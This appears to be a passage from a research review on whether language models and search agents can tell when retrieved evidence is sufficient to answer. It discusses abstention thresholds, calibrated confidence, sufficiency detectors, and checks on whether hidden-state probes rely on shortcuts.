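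The agents answered somewhat more often if they had found something useful earlier, so the negative values don't mean that they ignored the evidence. This behaviour is reasonable and may be a weak sign that they respond to having support. However, they didn't respond to a growing run of useless results. In a separate analysis that accounted for earlier useful evidence, Zhang and colleagues found that each further useless result slightly lowered the chance that the 7–8B models would stop.

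These judgements also differ from judging that the evidence is insufficient, because an agent can call the latest result useless when it already has what it needs. And if the evidence is insufficient, searching again is often right. The agents' mistake was to keep using a source that had stopped working, and avoiding that mistake requires estimating whether the next search will help. Zhang and colleagues asked for such estimates, but these didn't explain the behaviour either. At 595 points, Llama-3.1-8B reported a better chance of success from answering immediately, but it answered immediately at only 32 of them.

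The judgements came from asking the models, so the experiment doesn't show what the hidden states contain while an agent searches normally. But the question probably didn't create the judgements, because the open models often wrote similar ones in their own reasoning, and these agreed with the answers from the copied conversations 87–96% of the time.

### Searching without the supporting documents

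A model that keeps searching for missing evidence can do worse than one that doesn't search at all. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) tested six models on difficult web-research questions, using a fixed collection of documents. Without tools, the models answered an average of 26.1% of the questions correctly in at least one of four attempts. When they could search the collection but all the documents supporting the answer had been removed, the average was 6.2%. Every model did worse. MiniMax M2.5 dropped the most, from 44.5% to 8.0%, and Kimi-K2.6 dropped from 25.5% to 2.3%.

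The models evidently had answers in memory that they didn't give after searching. More than half of their search queries came from ideas that first appeared in their own reasoning, so *LiveBrowseComp* argues that they use search mainly to confirm guesses. When they find no support for a correct guess, misleading documents can draw them towards a wrong answer. But the scores don't distinguish wrong answers from abstentions. A model that declined to answer because it found no support for a correct guess would score lower, even though it had responded properly to missing evidence. Counting abstentions separately would show how much of the drop in scores comes from this.

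Non-exhaustive literature searches also found no probe trained on an agent's hidden states to predict whether the results gathered so far are enough to answer the question. Xie and colleagues' detector for stopping partway through a document is similar, but the model reads the text in a fixed order that it doesn't choose. *HALT* (2026) stops a search when a separate verifier finds that the results cover every step needed for the answer. It also describes an earlier system, SeaKR, which uses uncertainty measured from a model's internal states to decide whether to retrieve again, but van Buuren's results showed that a model can be certain without any evidence.

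Zhang and colleagues' search environment could supply the missing labels, because HotpotQA marks the two supporting paragraphs for each question. Researchers could compare cases where the agent has found one of these paragraphs with cases where it has found both, keeping the question and step the same, and test whether a probe separates them. This would extend Uyar's comparison from paragraphs placed together in one prompt to results an agent has gathered itself.

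## Can the signal decide when a system should abstain or look for more?

Models often fail to act on what a probe can read in their hidden states, so a developer may prefer to decide outside the model whether it should answer. After the model processes the question and the evidence, the system reads a score from the hidden state at the end of the prompt and compares it with a threshold before the model writes anything. If the score meets the threshold, the model answers. Otherwise the system searches again, asks the user for a detail, or abstains. Rep2Act does roughly this for images, and Probe&Prefill does it for tools.

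Reading the score takes almost no extra compute, because the model has to process the prompt anyway. The harder part is choosing a threshold and deciding what to do with queries that score below it.

### Setting the threshold

The threshold for answering follows from the penalty for a wrong answer, as in Kalai and colleagues' argument about test scores. If a right answer scores 1, a wrong one scores −c and abstaining scores 0, a model with a chance p of being right scores p(1 + c) − c on average by answering. It should therefore answer only when p is above c/(1 + c).

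*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) proposes writing such thresholds into the instructions of tests, and suggests 0.5, 0.75 and 0.9. These correspond to costs of 1, 3 and 9. (The paper prints 2 for the middle one, which must be a slip.)

The rule works only if p is calibrated, meaning that the model is right in 75% of the cases where p is 0.75. A sufficiency score isn't a calibrated chance of being right. Its scale is arbitrary, and Lavi and colleagues' direction needed a new cutoff for each dataset. A developer with labelled examples can fix that by converting the score into a probability u that the evidence is sufficient, but u still isn't p. If the model is right a fraction a of the time with sufficient evidence and a fraction b of the time without it, then

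p = ua + (1 − u)b,

and the probe supplies only u. Even a perfect detector, for which u is always 0 or 1, changes the decision only when the threshold lies between b and a. With a lower threshold the system should always answer, and with a higher one it should always abstain, even when the evidence is sufficient.

Telling a model the penalty for a wrong answer doesn't reliably make it abstain when it should. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested penalties of up to 100 points, and the models still answered almost every question. The researchers then applied the threshold c/(1 + c), where c is the penalty, to each model's stated confidence. On a very hard exam with penalties of 10 or more, this improved the scores of all ten models, but every score stayed below the zero that a system would get by always abstaining. The stated confidence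 was far too high. Gemini 3 Flash stated 89% confidence on average and was off by about 50 percentage points.

*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) found that Gemma 27B has its own threshold for answering. Without instructions, it was equally likely to answer or abstain when its confidence was 38.6%, as if the penalty for a wrong answer were only 0.63 times the reward for a right one. When given a threshold, it only partly followed it, weighting its own confidence about two thirds as much as it should have. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) points out that training with a fixed penalty gives a model a fixed threshold, and instead trains models to follow whichever target the prompt states.

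### When few queries lack evidence

Suppose a probe flags 85% of the queries with insufficient evidence and wrongly flags 15% of the others. How much a flag can be trusted depends on how common insufficient evidence is. The table shows the calculation for 1,000 queries.

| | Half insufficient | 20% insufficient | 5% insufficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insufficient queries | 500 | 200 | 50 |
| Insufficient queries flagged | 425 | 170 | 42.5 |
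| Sufficient queries flagged by mistake | 75 | 120 | 142.5 |
| Share of flags that are correct | 85% | 59% | 23% |

Most probe test sets have a proportion of insufficient queries close to that in the first column. AUROC is the same in all three columns, so a published AUROC doesn't show the drop in the share of flags that are correct. To keep 59% of flags correct when only 5% of queries are insufficient, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 15% to about 3%. Better retrieval makes the problem worse because it leaves fewer insufficient cases.

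Whether 23% is acceptable depends on what the system does with a flag. Running one more search for each of the 185 flagged queries may take few resources, but refusing them all would turn away about 142 users whose answer was in the passages.

### Right answers from insufficient context

Joren and colleagues measured the fractions a and b for several models from 2024. The questions came from HotpotQA, the answerable half of MuSiQue, and FreshQA, a set about facts that change over time. Gemini 1.5 Pro judged whether the passages were sufficient. It had agreed with human labels on 93% of 115 deliberately difficult examples. The table gives the percentage of questions answered correctly with sufficient and with insufficient context.

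| Model | FreshQA | MuSiQue | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 89 / 41 | 83 / 50 | 68 / 49 |
| GPT-4o | 89 / 44 | 83 / 61 | 72 / 60 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 73 / 33 | 74 / 40 | 67 / 38 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 28 / 7 | 23 / 10 | 64 / 38 |

Joren and colleagues think memory explains most of the right answers that models give with insufficient context, but models also got some questions right that they had failed without any passages. Some of these were yes-or-no questions or offered only two options. For others, the passages supplied part of the answer. For example, one context named the actresses in the film *Claudine's Return* but not one actress's role in a television series, so a model that remembered the role could combine the two facts.

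Sufficient context didn't guarantee a right answer either. On the 115 human-labelled examples, Gemini 1.5 Pro gave wrong answers to 14% of the questions with sufficient context and abstained on only 2%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet got 3% wrong and abstained on 11%. Some apparent errors occurred because the reference answer disagreed with the passage, and others because the model failed to combine facts it had been given. Passages also made models less likely to abstain. Claude 3.5 Sonnet abstained on 84% of questions without passages and 52% with them.

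A rule of abstaining whenever the context is insufficient would therefore discard many correct answers. In the human-labelled set, 52 of the contexts were insufficient. GPT-4o answered 20 of those questions, 12 correctly, so the rule would lose 12 right answers to prevent 8 wrong ones. That is worthwhile only if a wrong answer does more than 1.5 times as much harm as a right answer does good. Gemini 1.5 Pro gave 5 right answers and 21 wrong ones, so for that model the rule is worthwhile if a wrong answer does more than about a quarter as much harm as a right answer does good. The samples are tiny, but they show that the same label can justify abstaining in one model and answering in another.

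Joren and colleagues called the rule "heavy-handed" and instead combined the sufficiency label with the model's confidence. For open models, they sampled 20 answers and asked the model five times whether an answer was correct. For closed models, they asked for an answer and the probability that it was correct. A logistic regression then predicted mistakes from the confidence and the label, and the system abstained when the predicted risk was too high.

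Adding the label to confidence raised the share of given answers that were right by up to 2–10%, depending on the model and dataset. The largest gain, over 10%, was for Gemma on HotpotQA when it answered only its safest questions. For Gemma on MuSiQue, the regression gave the label no weight. Joren and colleagues suggest that Gemma made so many mistakes there that its confidence already predicted most of them. Their labeling method may also have contributed. To save computation, a smaller rater judged the passages in chunks of 1,600 tokens and called the context sufficient if any one chunk was, which fails when a question needs facts from two chunks.

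They also tried to train Mistral 7B to abstain, using 2,000 examples in which "I don't know" replaced the answers to 400 questions with insufficient context. This backfired. On MuSiQue, the model abstained on 2% of questions after training, down from 12%, and its wrong answers rose from 59% to 75%.

Abstaining whenever the evidence is insufficient still makes sense if the answer has to rest on the source. Someone who asks whether an insurance policy covers flood damage wants to know what that policy states. A lucky guess based on typical policies is of little use because the customer can't rely on it in a dispute. Unsupported right answers then count for nothing, so b is effectively zero, and a sufficiency detector is useful for any wrong-answer penalty up to a/(1 − a). Above that, the model is too unreliable to answer even with the right text.

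### Predicting success as the evidence changes

Where any right answer will do, the threshold rule needs an estimate of p, and Li and colleagues trained models to give one. Their method, SuffiCE, starts from several versions of each problem that contain different pieces of the evidence. The training target p̂ for each version is the model's success rate over ten sampled answers. A prompt then asks the model whether its information is enough, with A for answering now and S for seeking more. If ℓ_A and ℓ_S are the logits of the two letters, the confidence is

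q = exp(ℓ_A) / (exp(ℓ_A) + exp(ℓ_S)).

Li and colleagues fine-tuned a copy of the model to minimise the loss −p̂ log q − (1 − p̂) log(1 − q), which is lowest on average when q equals the true success rate.

Training on several versions of the same problem, each with different evidence, is essential. If a model's confidence in every version equaled the problem's average success rate, it would be perfectly calibrated, but it wouldn't change when decisive evidence arrived, so a system couldn't use it to decide when to stop searching. A model trained only on complete evidence learned which problems are hard and did worse on every measure.

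The next table shows results for Qwen3.5-9B on hospital records (MIMIC), medical exam cases (MedQA) and MuSiQue. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the confidence and the measured success rate, so lower is better. "Rescaled" means the researchers adjusted the untrained model's confidence to fit the training data without changing the order of the cases.

| Dataset | Brier, untrained | Brier, rescaled | Brier, SuffiCE | AUROC, untrained | AUROC, SuffiCE |
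|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC | 0.124 | 0.110 | 0.098 | 0.689 | 0.819 |
| MedQA | 0.268 | 0.134 | 0.107 | 0.746 | 0.815 |
| MuSiQue | 0.197 | 0.099 | 0.078 | 0.752 | 0.828 |

Across four models, SuffiCE lowered the Brier score by 20–60% compared with the untrained confidence, but by only 5–28% compared with the rescaled confidence. On MedQA and MuSiQue, simple rescaling accounts for about four fifths of the improvement in the table. The rise in AUROC is better evidence that training taught the model something, because rescaling can't change AUROC.

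The untrained model's main fault was that its confidence rose with any relevant paragraph. On three-step chains in MuSiQue, its confidence with the first two paragraphs was 0.71, though those two almost never lead to a right answer. After training it was 0.16. In the case of the newborn with Hirschsprung disease, confidence with the history and the X-ray was 0.99 before training and 0.51 after, while the true success rate was 0.40. If the penalty for a wrong diagnosis equaled the reward for a right one, the trained model would mistakenly answer, because its confidence was just above the break-even point of 0.50 while the true success rate was below it. If the penalty were three times the reward, the model would wait for the biopsy, which raised its confidence to 0.97.

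Calibration can get worse when the questions change. After training on the exam cases, the model ranked the hospital cases better than before, with an AUROC of 0.746, but its Brier score worsened from 0.124 to 0.167. A hospital that adopted the method would need its own labelled cases to calibrate the scores.

SuffiCE trains a model to predict its own success rather than probing it, so its results don't show that the model already contained a good estimate before this training. Li and colleagues also trained a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model to predict Kimi K2.6's success without seeing Kimi's answers. The Qwen model's Brier scores were as good as or better than those of Kimi K2.6 trained to predict its own success. Most of the information needed for the estimate therefore seems to be in the question and the evidence, where another capable model can also find it.

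### Testing whether the answer follows the text

*Twin Worlds* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a test for answers that must rest on the source, and it uses only the model's outputs. Software replaces the people, places, organisations and dates in the question and passages with invented ones of the same type. The model answers the altered question, and the software changes any invented names in the answer back to the originals. This is done three times with different names. The system keeps its original answer if at least two of the three converted answers match it, and otherwise abstains.

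In one example, a passage mentions that the footballer Gareth Bale spent much of his career as a winger, and the question is what position he played in his final season. The model answered "winger". When an invented name replaced Bale's, the model answered "winger" once and found no information twice, so the system abstained.

With GPT-5.1, the *Twin Worlds* method abstained on 70% of the questions in FaithEval, none of which can be answered from the passages. Joren and colleagues' sufficiency check abstained on 71%. But on MIRAGE, where GPT-5.1 answered more than 90% of questions correctly without help, the sufficiency check abstained half the time, while *Twin Worlds* almost never did.

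On 200 hard unanswerable questions, *Twin Worlds* abstained on 71%, the sufficiency check on 11%, and a check for agreement between repeated answers on 9%. Nguyen and colleagues had picked those questions because the other two checks favoured answering them, which makes the comparison less fair. Methods that played no part in the selection abstained on 18–31%, which is a more informative comparison.

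Changing the names exposes answers that depend on what the model memorized about real people and places, but it can miss a guess that the passage itself suggests. If the small model answers "Berlin" because the university passage mentions a move to Berlin, it may answer "Valdecor" when the passage mentions a move to Valdecor. "Valdecor" translates back to "Berlin", so the two answers would match and the error would go undetected.

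### Naming what is missing

A score can trigger another search but doesn't indicate what to search for. In *Knowing What's Missing*, Jain and Garimella (2025) ask a small model five times what information the passages lack. Their software picks the reply closest in meaning to the others, and a larger model then looks for that information in the passages. The context counts as sufficient if the larger model finds the information. Otherwise it counts as insufficient, and the missing information can be used as the next search query.

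Asking several times matters because the replies vary. One passage reported that Metallica's earnings rose to $43.1 million in 2004 because of a tour. The model was asked what information was missing to work out how much the band earned from the tour. It replied once that nothing was missing and once that the passage gave only total earnings. The final check corrected up to 37% of the mistakes that remained after the five replies.

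On HotpotQA, the method was only slightly more accurate than asking GPT-4o directly with Joren and colleagues' prompt (85.2% compared with 84.0%). The gain was larger on MuSiQue with its unanswerable twins (72.1% compared with 59.5%) and on questions about BBC articles (78.8% compared with 63.9%). The method was less accurate than asking GPT-4o on SQuAD 2.0 (69.5% compared with 82.9%) and FaithEval (57.6% compared with 78.1%).

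Jain and Garimella attribute these failures to a difference in strictness, since their checker accepted reasonable inferences and the two benchmarks did not. One of their examples suggests that the stricter standard can be justified. A passage lists the companies that operate trains in Victoria, Australia, and the question is who owns the rail lines. The checker inferred that the operators did, but the sentence that the dataset's makers had removed described the lines as government-owned.

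A stricter prompt raised accuracy to 84.1% on SQuAD 2.0 and 90.2% on FaithEval. Every FaithEval question in this test lacks an answer, so a checker that rejected everything would score 100%. The FaithEval result therefore shows only that the checker became stricter. A developer can choose the strictness to suit the application, but has to do so before seeing which setting scores best.

### Searching again

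Another search is worth its price only if it is likely to find something. Suppose the system would otherwise abstain, the search finds decisive evidence with probability r, and the model then answers correctly with probability a. If the search fails, the system abstains after all. The search is worth

r[a(1 + c) − c]

before its cost. With c = 3, a = 0.9 and r = 0.3, this is 0.18, so the system should pay for the search only if it costs less than 0.18 of the value of a right answer. An insufficiency signal is no guide to r. It could be equally strong for a fact on the next page of results and for one that nobody has ever recorded.

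In *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models*, Xie, Gopinath and colleagues (2026) tested nine models on answerable questions and on questions that no search can settle, such as who won the 2030 World Cup. Searching raised accuracy on the answerable questions from 55.5% to 68.8% on average, but lowered correct abstention on the others from 54.7% to 47.7%. When o4-mini could search up to 19 times, its accuracy levelled off after about seven searches, while its abstention kept getting worse and the cost per correct response kept rising.

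The models abstained least on underspecified questions, at 22.0% with search. "What is the capital of Georgia?" could refer to the country or the American state, and more documents about both won't reveal which one the user meant, so the system should ask. A system that searches whenever it detects insufficient evidence would handle these questions badly, so it also needs some way to tell why the evidence is insufficient.

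### Reading the activations or asking a model

To find out whether the evidence is sufficient, a developer can train a probe, ask the answering model, or use a second model or a longer procedure. These methods differ considerably in what they require.

| Method | Access to the answering model's hidden states | Examples needed in advance | Extra computation per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe at the end of the prompt | Yes | Hundreds to thousands, with labels | Almost none |
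| Asking the answering model | No | Few or none | One short reply |
| Rating by a second model | No | Few or none | The second model reads all the passages |
| SuffiCE | No, if a second model makes the estimate | Hundreds, with ten graded answers each | The estimator reads all the passages |
| Identify-then-verify | No | None | Five replies from a small model and one from a large model |
| *Twin Worlds* | No | 500, to set the threshold | Three more answers |

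In Xie and colleagues' experiments on stopping partway through a document, the advantage of probes over asking the model shrank as models grew, so small models have the most to gain from a probe. With Qwen2.5-14B and long documents, the system took 8.1 seconds per question with probes, 9.0 seconds when it read the whole document, and 10.5 seconds when it asked the model after each chunk. But asking gave slightly more correct answers than probes did, 37.6% compared with 36.5%.

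It is unclear whether the advantage keeps shrinking. Li and colleagues compared SuffiCE with asking each model for a probability, and on MuSiQue the gap in AUROC fell from 0.22 in their smallest model to 0.06 in Kimi K2.6. On the two medical datasets, the gap grew from between 0.03 and 0.07 to about 0.15. Probes may also improve as models get larger. *What Am I Missing?* (2026), which uses a probe to decide when a model should ask a teacher for help, found the probe's scores were better calibrated in larger models. A large model that judges well on average can still heavily favor one answer, as Claude Haiku 4.5 did when it called most of He and Chen's answerable questions unanswerable.

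Small models often can't use a prompted judgement at all. *MoE-Context* (2026) hides parts of the input that a model seems not to need and lets the model ask for them back. The small model in its tests asked far too often, even when the answer was visible. It got only 44 of 120 questions right when nothing was hidden. But when the only hidden part was the one it needed and it asked for something back, it named the right part all 72 times.

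With a probe trained to find the right settings file, the model ranked the needed part first on 111 of 120 questions for that task, up from 81. On a different task, the same probe lowered the number from 61 to 16, usually because it picked a settings file. A developer who installs a probe therefore has to keep testing it as the queries change. A prompted judgement can also fail on new material, but it doesn't carry over a preference for settings files.

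A probe should also have to outperform signals that need less computation than a second model. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) compared a hidden-state probe with the entropy of the model's first output token, which many systems can compute without access to the hidden states. The probe was better at predicting whether any of six answers would be right in a Llama model (by 0.15 AUROC) and a Gemma model (by 0.11), but not in a Qwen model, where both scored 0.88. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* found that hidden states improved predictions of correctness by at most about 3 percentage points over predictions from the question's wording and category, a difference within the noise.

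Probes look most attractive to a company that runs its own open-weight model, gets similar questions every day and can't wait for another model's assessment. *Confidence-Based Response Abstinence* (Huang, Datla and colleagues, 2025) describes a probe-based system for customer support at a financial firm. The system uses activations from the feed-forward blocks of Llama 3.1 8B to estimate whether a response is correct, and withholds the response if confidence is low. Using activations from layer 16 alone preserved accuracy and reduced the delay. Like SuffiCE, the system estimates the chance that a response is correct, so it would pass a correct answer that the firm's documents don't support.

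## How can one check that a probe reads the evidence and not a shortcut?

A probe that separates sufficient from insufficient cases may be using some other difference between them. The hidden state at the end of the prompt is computed from the whole prompt, so it also reflects the passage's length, the question's phrasing and the number of words the two share. Suppose a researcher makes insufficient cases for the Meitner question by swapping in a passage about tram timetables. A probe could then get a perfect score by detecting whether the passage mentions Meitner. That probe would fail on the university passage, which mentions her but doesn't give her birthplace.

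Part of the judgment that the evidence is insufficient may also come from the probe rather than the model. The probe is a trained classifier, and with enough examples it can learn to combine pieces of information that the model holds but never combines.

### Random labels

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure how much of a score could come from the probe. They studied ELMo, an early language model. A probe received ELMo's vector for one word in a sentence and had to choose the word's part of speech from 45 tags. They then made a control task by giving every word in the vocabulary one random tag, so that each occurrence of "run" might count as an adverb. Grammar is no help with these tags, and a probe can only recognise the word and remember its tag. The difference between the two accuracies is the probe's selectivity:

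selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task.

A linear probe got 97.2% of the real tags right and 71.2% of the random ones, so its selectivity, the difference between the two, was 26.0 points. A small neural network got 97.3% and 92.8%, for a selectivity of 4.5. The network's score on the real task is therefore weak evidence about ELMo, because the network could learn almost any labelling of words. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% compared with 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 compared with 26.0). Its higher accuracy on the first layer may only mean that words are easier to recognise there.

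The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) still presents control tasks as a standard baseline, but they have critics. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the best model for such a task is a pure memoriser, so the task looks nothing like language. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) describes a probe that got 74.48% of the random tags right, only 19.80 points below its score on the real ones. This made it the least selective probe in the comparison, although other tests had suggested the opposite. The paper questions the assumption that random labels can't match anything in the representation. A word's vector does encode which word it is, and the random tags depend only on that.

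Random labels are even less informative when the probe is for sufficiency than when it is for a property of words. A probe can memorise a word's random tag in training and meet the same word again in the test, but a particular question with a particular set of passages usually occurs only once. If a researcher labels each case at random, no probe can predict the labels of new cases, however powerful it is. Huq, Child and colleagues (2026) ran this check in *Knowing Before Answering* on a probe with three possible labels, and its accuracy fell to chance (0.332). That is good evidence against mistakes such as test cases leaking into the training set, but it doesn't rule out a shortcut, because a probe that relied entirely on passage length would also have fallen to chance.

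A more useful control targets the suspected shortcut. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict which hidden states from a model's written reasoning lead to success when copied into another run. Early states succeed more often, so a probe could do well by detecting position. One control therefore shuffles the real labels among states at the same position. A probe that only detected position would do equally well with the shuffled labels. But AUROC was higher with the real labels for all 50 probes, by an average of 0.284 in a Llama model and 0.263 in a Qwen model.

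The same control would suit Xie and colleagues' detector for stopping partway through a document, where longer prefixes are more often sufficient. Shuffling the labels among prefixes that cover the same fraction of the document would not change the expected score of a rule based on length, so any drop in the probes' score would come from something else in the text.

### Probes that hardly need the evidence

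The clearest demonstration of a shortcut comes from probes that detect made-up answers. In *Do RAG Hallucination Probes Need the Context?*, Magata and Shimomura gave finished answers to a model, some correct and others plausible but wrong, and recorded its activations. They compared probes on three kinds of input: the answer alone, the question with the answer, and both with the retrieved context. A probe that checks an answer against the context should do much worse when the context is missing.

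On PHANTOM, a set of financial questions about long documents, a probe with the full input scored 0.97 on AUPRC. This measure averages precision over all thresholds, and guessing scores the share of positive cases. The answer alone accounted for 80.6% of the gain over guessing. If half the cases were positive, for example, a probe that had seen neither the question nor the document would have scored

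0.50 + 0.806 × (0.97 − 0.50) = 0.88.

For the second test set, Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote a wrong answer to each question after seeing the context and the correct answer. The probe did nearly as well with the answer alone as with the full input, perhaps because it could detect Gemini's writing style. On TruthfulQA, where people wrote the answers, the answer alone was much less informative, and adding the question helped modestly.

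Magata and Shimomura also shuffled the labels and ran a control with hashed answers. The results indicated that the signal came from the natural wording of the answers, not from a leak in the experiment. The 80.6% is easy to misread because partial-input tests show only what information is available from each part, and a probe with the full input might get some of that information from the context instead. The audit does show that a high score on these benchmarks is weak evidence that a probe compares the answer with its source.

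Hussain and Kantarcioglu (2026), in *PARALLAX*, found a similar problem across 22 detection methods, twelve models and six datasets. In four of the datasets, the prompt contains both a correct and a made-up answer. On one of these, HaluEval, a measure of word similarity between the answers reached an AUROC of 0.98 without access to any model. The measure uses the reference answer, which a deployed detector wouldn't have, so it may overstate the shortcut available to a probe. In the other two, models wrote the answers freely. On HaluBench, two kinds of supervised probe reached about 0.91, while methods that need no labels were near chance. On RAGTruth, a set of responses based on retrieved text, every method scored between 0.43 and 0.57.

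Yao and colleagues' image probes read the answer tokens, so they would need an answer-only audit. The probes of Lavi and colleagues, Uyar, and He and Chen read the hidden state at the end of the prompt, before the model has written an answer, so they can't exploit the answer's wording. But either the question or the evidence in the prompt could reveal the label by itself, as the wording of SQuAD 2.0's trick questions might. A sufficiency probe therefore needs an equivalent audit with the question alone, the evidence alone, and both together.

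### The question alone and the evidence alone

*Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts* (Seo, Lee and Yeo, 2025) describes how a probe can use features of the question to predict whether a model will answer correctly from memory. If the model is good at science and poor at history, the probe can predict an error for every history question. It can also predict success for yes-or-no questions, because guessing gets half of them right. Finally, it can predict errors by learning which subjects have incomplete answer keys. For example, a dataset that accepts only "physics" as Daniel Bernoulli's field marks other correct answers as errors.

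To isolate what the model contributes, Seo and colleagues subtract the score available from the question from the full score. A similar subtraction for sufficiency would be

gain = AUROC(question and evidence) − the higher of AUROC(question alone) and AUROC(evidence alone).

If a probe scores 0.90 with the full input, 0.60 with the question alone and 0.80 with the passages alone, the gain over the passages alone is only 0.10. Reporting only the 0.90 would make the gain look much larger.

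Keeping the question fixed and changing the evidence, as Uyar did, forces the question-only score to 0.5 but not the evidence-only score. In Uyar's insufficient contexts, an outside paragraph replaces one of the two supporting ones, so a probe might learn whether any two paragraphs fit together, without comparing them with the question. The word-overlap classifier and the question-only control don't test for this shortcut. A direct test would be to remove the question from the prompt and retrain the probe on the paragraphs alone.

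*Same Evidence, Different Target* (2026), a study of how diagnostic findings bear on causal questions, uses partial inputs in this way. One version of its prompt replaces the finding with a note that it is missing, and another contains only the finding. The study then uses the same procedure to fit a new probe to the hidden states from each version. Refitting matters because removing part of a prompt shifts the hidden states, and that shift alone might make an old probe fail.

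Huq and colleagues' benchmark meets more of these requirements than most. They took 2,391 questions from TriviaQA, HotpotQA and Natural Questions and replaced the names in the documents with invented ones, so that a model couldn't answer from memory. Each question appears three times, with five documents each time:

- "Answer" contains the document that answers the question and four others that a keyword search found.
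- "Refuse" contains five documents from the search, none of which is the source of the answer.
- "Conflict" contains the source document, a copy of it with a different answer, and three others.

A logistic regression trained on the hidden state at the last token of the prompt predicted the label with an accuracy of 0.69 to 0.91 across 16 models with 90 million to 32 billion parameters, where chance was 0.33. A classifier based on the words of the question and documents scored 0.356, and a separate model trained to judge whether one text supports another scored 0.369.

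These text baselines are weaker than they look. The first adds up a weight for each word, so it can't compare the question with a document or one document with another. Each question appears equally often under all three labels, and documents that answer one question serve as distractors for others, so this baseline was always likely to score near chance. But simple comparisons between texts could reveal a lot about the label. Two almost identical documents are a sign of "Conflict", whatever the question is. In "Refuse", the best-matching document probably shares fewer words with the question than the source document does in "Answer". A baseline with one feature for each of these comparisons would be a fairer test of the probe, especially since word overlap alone did well on Uyar's data.

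A text baseline can also be too strong for a probe to beat. In *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, a probe used hidden states from the first 48 tokens of a reply to predict whether the eventual answer would be correct. On replies that hadn't yet stated an answer, its AUROC was 0.758, compared with 0.641 for a classifier based on words. But a fine-tuned language model given the same text predicted correctness better than the word classifier, and the probe didn't beat it across questions. This counts against the claim that the hidden states held information about correctness that was missing from the text.

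The same result would not count against a sufficiency probe, because sufficiency depends only on the question and the evidence. A good enough reader should therefore always match the probe. The important comparison is with shallow features such as overlap and length, which can't separate the birth passage from the university passage for the right reason.

### Kinds of gap the probe has not seen

A probe may also learn how one dataset makes its unanswerable cases, so researchers test it on cases made differently. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?*, Heindrich, Torr and colleagues (2025) trained linear probes on an instruction-tuned Gemma 2 model's hidden states for 2,000 SQuAD examples. They compared these probes with single latents from sparse autoencoders, which Ferrando and colleagues used to find directions for known and unknown names. Heindrich's team hoped that the latents would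 capture an abstract idea of answerability and so transfer better.

On SQuAD, the linear probes were right about 90% of the time and the best latents about 80%. The next table shows the results on four other tests, at layer 31.

| Test | Answerable example | Unanswerable example | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equations | n = 53, v = 90; what is n / v? | n = 17, u = 38; what is n × t? | The probe and several latents did well |
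| Short passages | "Singapore has reported 16 deaths." Where? | "Showed the arrest of the prime suspect." Where? | A few latents matched the probe |
| Yes-or-no questions | Is season 14 the last, when the passage mentions a fifteenth? | A question with the passage from a similar question | The latents did badly |
| Celebrities | How old is Gerard Butler? | How old is Tania Scott (an invented name)? | A few latents did well, but the probe did badly |

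At layer 20, performance on the equations was considerably worse. Heindrich and colleagues also trained ten linear probes on different samples of SQuAD. The probes' directions were very similar, but their accuracy on the other tests varied widely. Rewording the prompt in five ways made little difference on SQuAD. A probe can therefore look stable on its own dataset while its behaviour on other data depends on small chance differences in training.

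The celebrity result is arguably not a failure, because the article in the prompt mentions a person but gives no age, whether the person is Gerard Butler or Tania Scott. Both contexts are insufficient by Joren and colleagues' definition, so a signal that tracks only missing evidence should be equally strong for both. A latent that separates them probably responds to familiar names. Researchers should therefore decide before a transfer test which gaps the signal should cover, since success on every kind of "unanswerable" question would suggest something broader than missing evidence. Lavi and colleagues' direction has this problem, because it also flags subjective questions that come without a passage.

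When Heindrich and colleagues searched on each test's own data, they found latents with accuracies above 80% for every test. They had missed these latents when searching on SQuAD. Combining several latents improved accuracy on SQuAD, but was no better than using the best single latent on the other tests. Training on the yes-or-no questions instead of SQuAD made most results worse, perhaps because every unanswerable case among them pairs a question with a mismatched passage.

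*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) also reports disappointing results for sparse autoencoders, tested on 113 classification tasks. When the best method was chosen on validation data, adding autoencoder probes to a set of ordinary methods did not improve results overall. On eight tasks where the test data differed from the training data, for example in language, the autoencoder probes often generalised worse than logistic regression.

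Changes in format can affect a probe as much as changes in the gap. Huq and colleagues' probe lost accuracy when the question came before the documents instead of after them, and when the context had more than the five documents it had trained on. Without retraining, versions of the probe for four model families were right 84–92% of the time on RAGTruth, where Hussain and Kantarcioglu found nothing that worked. The two results aren't directly comparable, because accuracy depends on how common each label is. In Hussain and Kantarcioglu's sample of 500 responses, always choosing the more common label would give 69% accuracy.

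### Detecting and steering with the same direction

To test whether a model uses the information a probe finds, researchers often push the hidden state along the probe's direction. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* gives a reason for caution, because the direction that best detects a property may be a poor one to push along.

For example, suppose a hidden state consists of two numbers. Both rise by the same amount as the passage gets longer, and the first also rises by 1 when evidence is missing. If passages with and without missing evidence are equally long on average, the difference in means is (1, 0). A probe does better with (1, −1), because subtracting the second number from the first cancels the effect of length. But if only the first number affects abstention, pushing the hidden state along (1, 0) has about 1.4 times the effect of a push of the same size along (1,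 −1), because the latter moves the second number as far as the first.

The experiments used a family of directions that runs between these two extremes,

w(λ) ∝ (Σ + λI)⁻¹ Δμ.

Here Δμ is the difference between the two groups' means, Σ describes how hidden states vary within each group, I is the identity matrix, and λ sets how much to ignore that variation. A small λ gives a direction that corrects for variation within the groups, such as variation caused by length, and a very large λ gives the direction of Δμ. To compare directions fairly, the strength of each push was adjusted so that all the pushes changed the model's predictions on unrelated sentences by the same amount.

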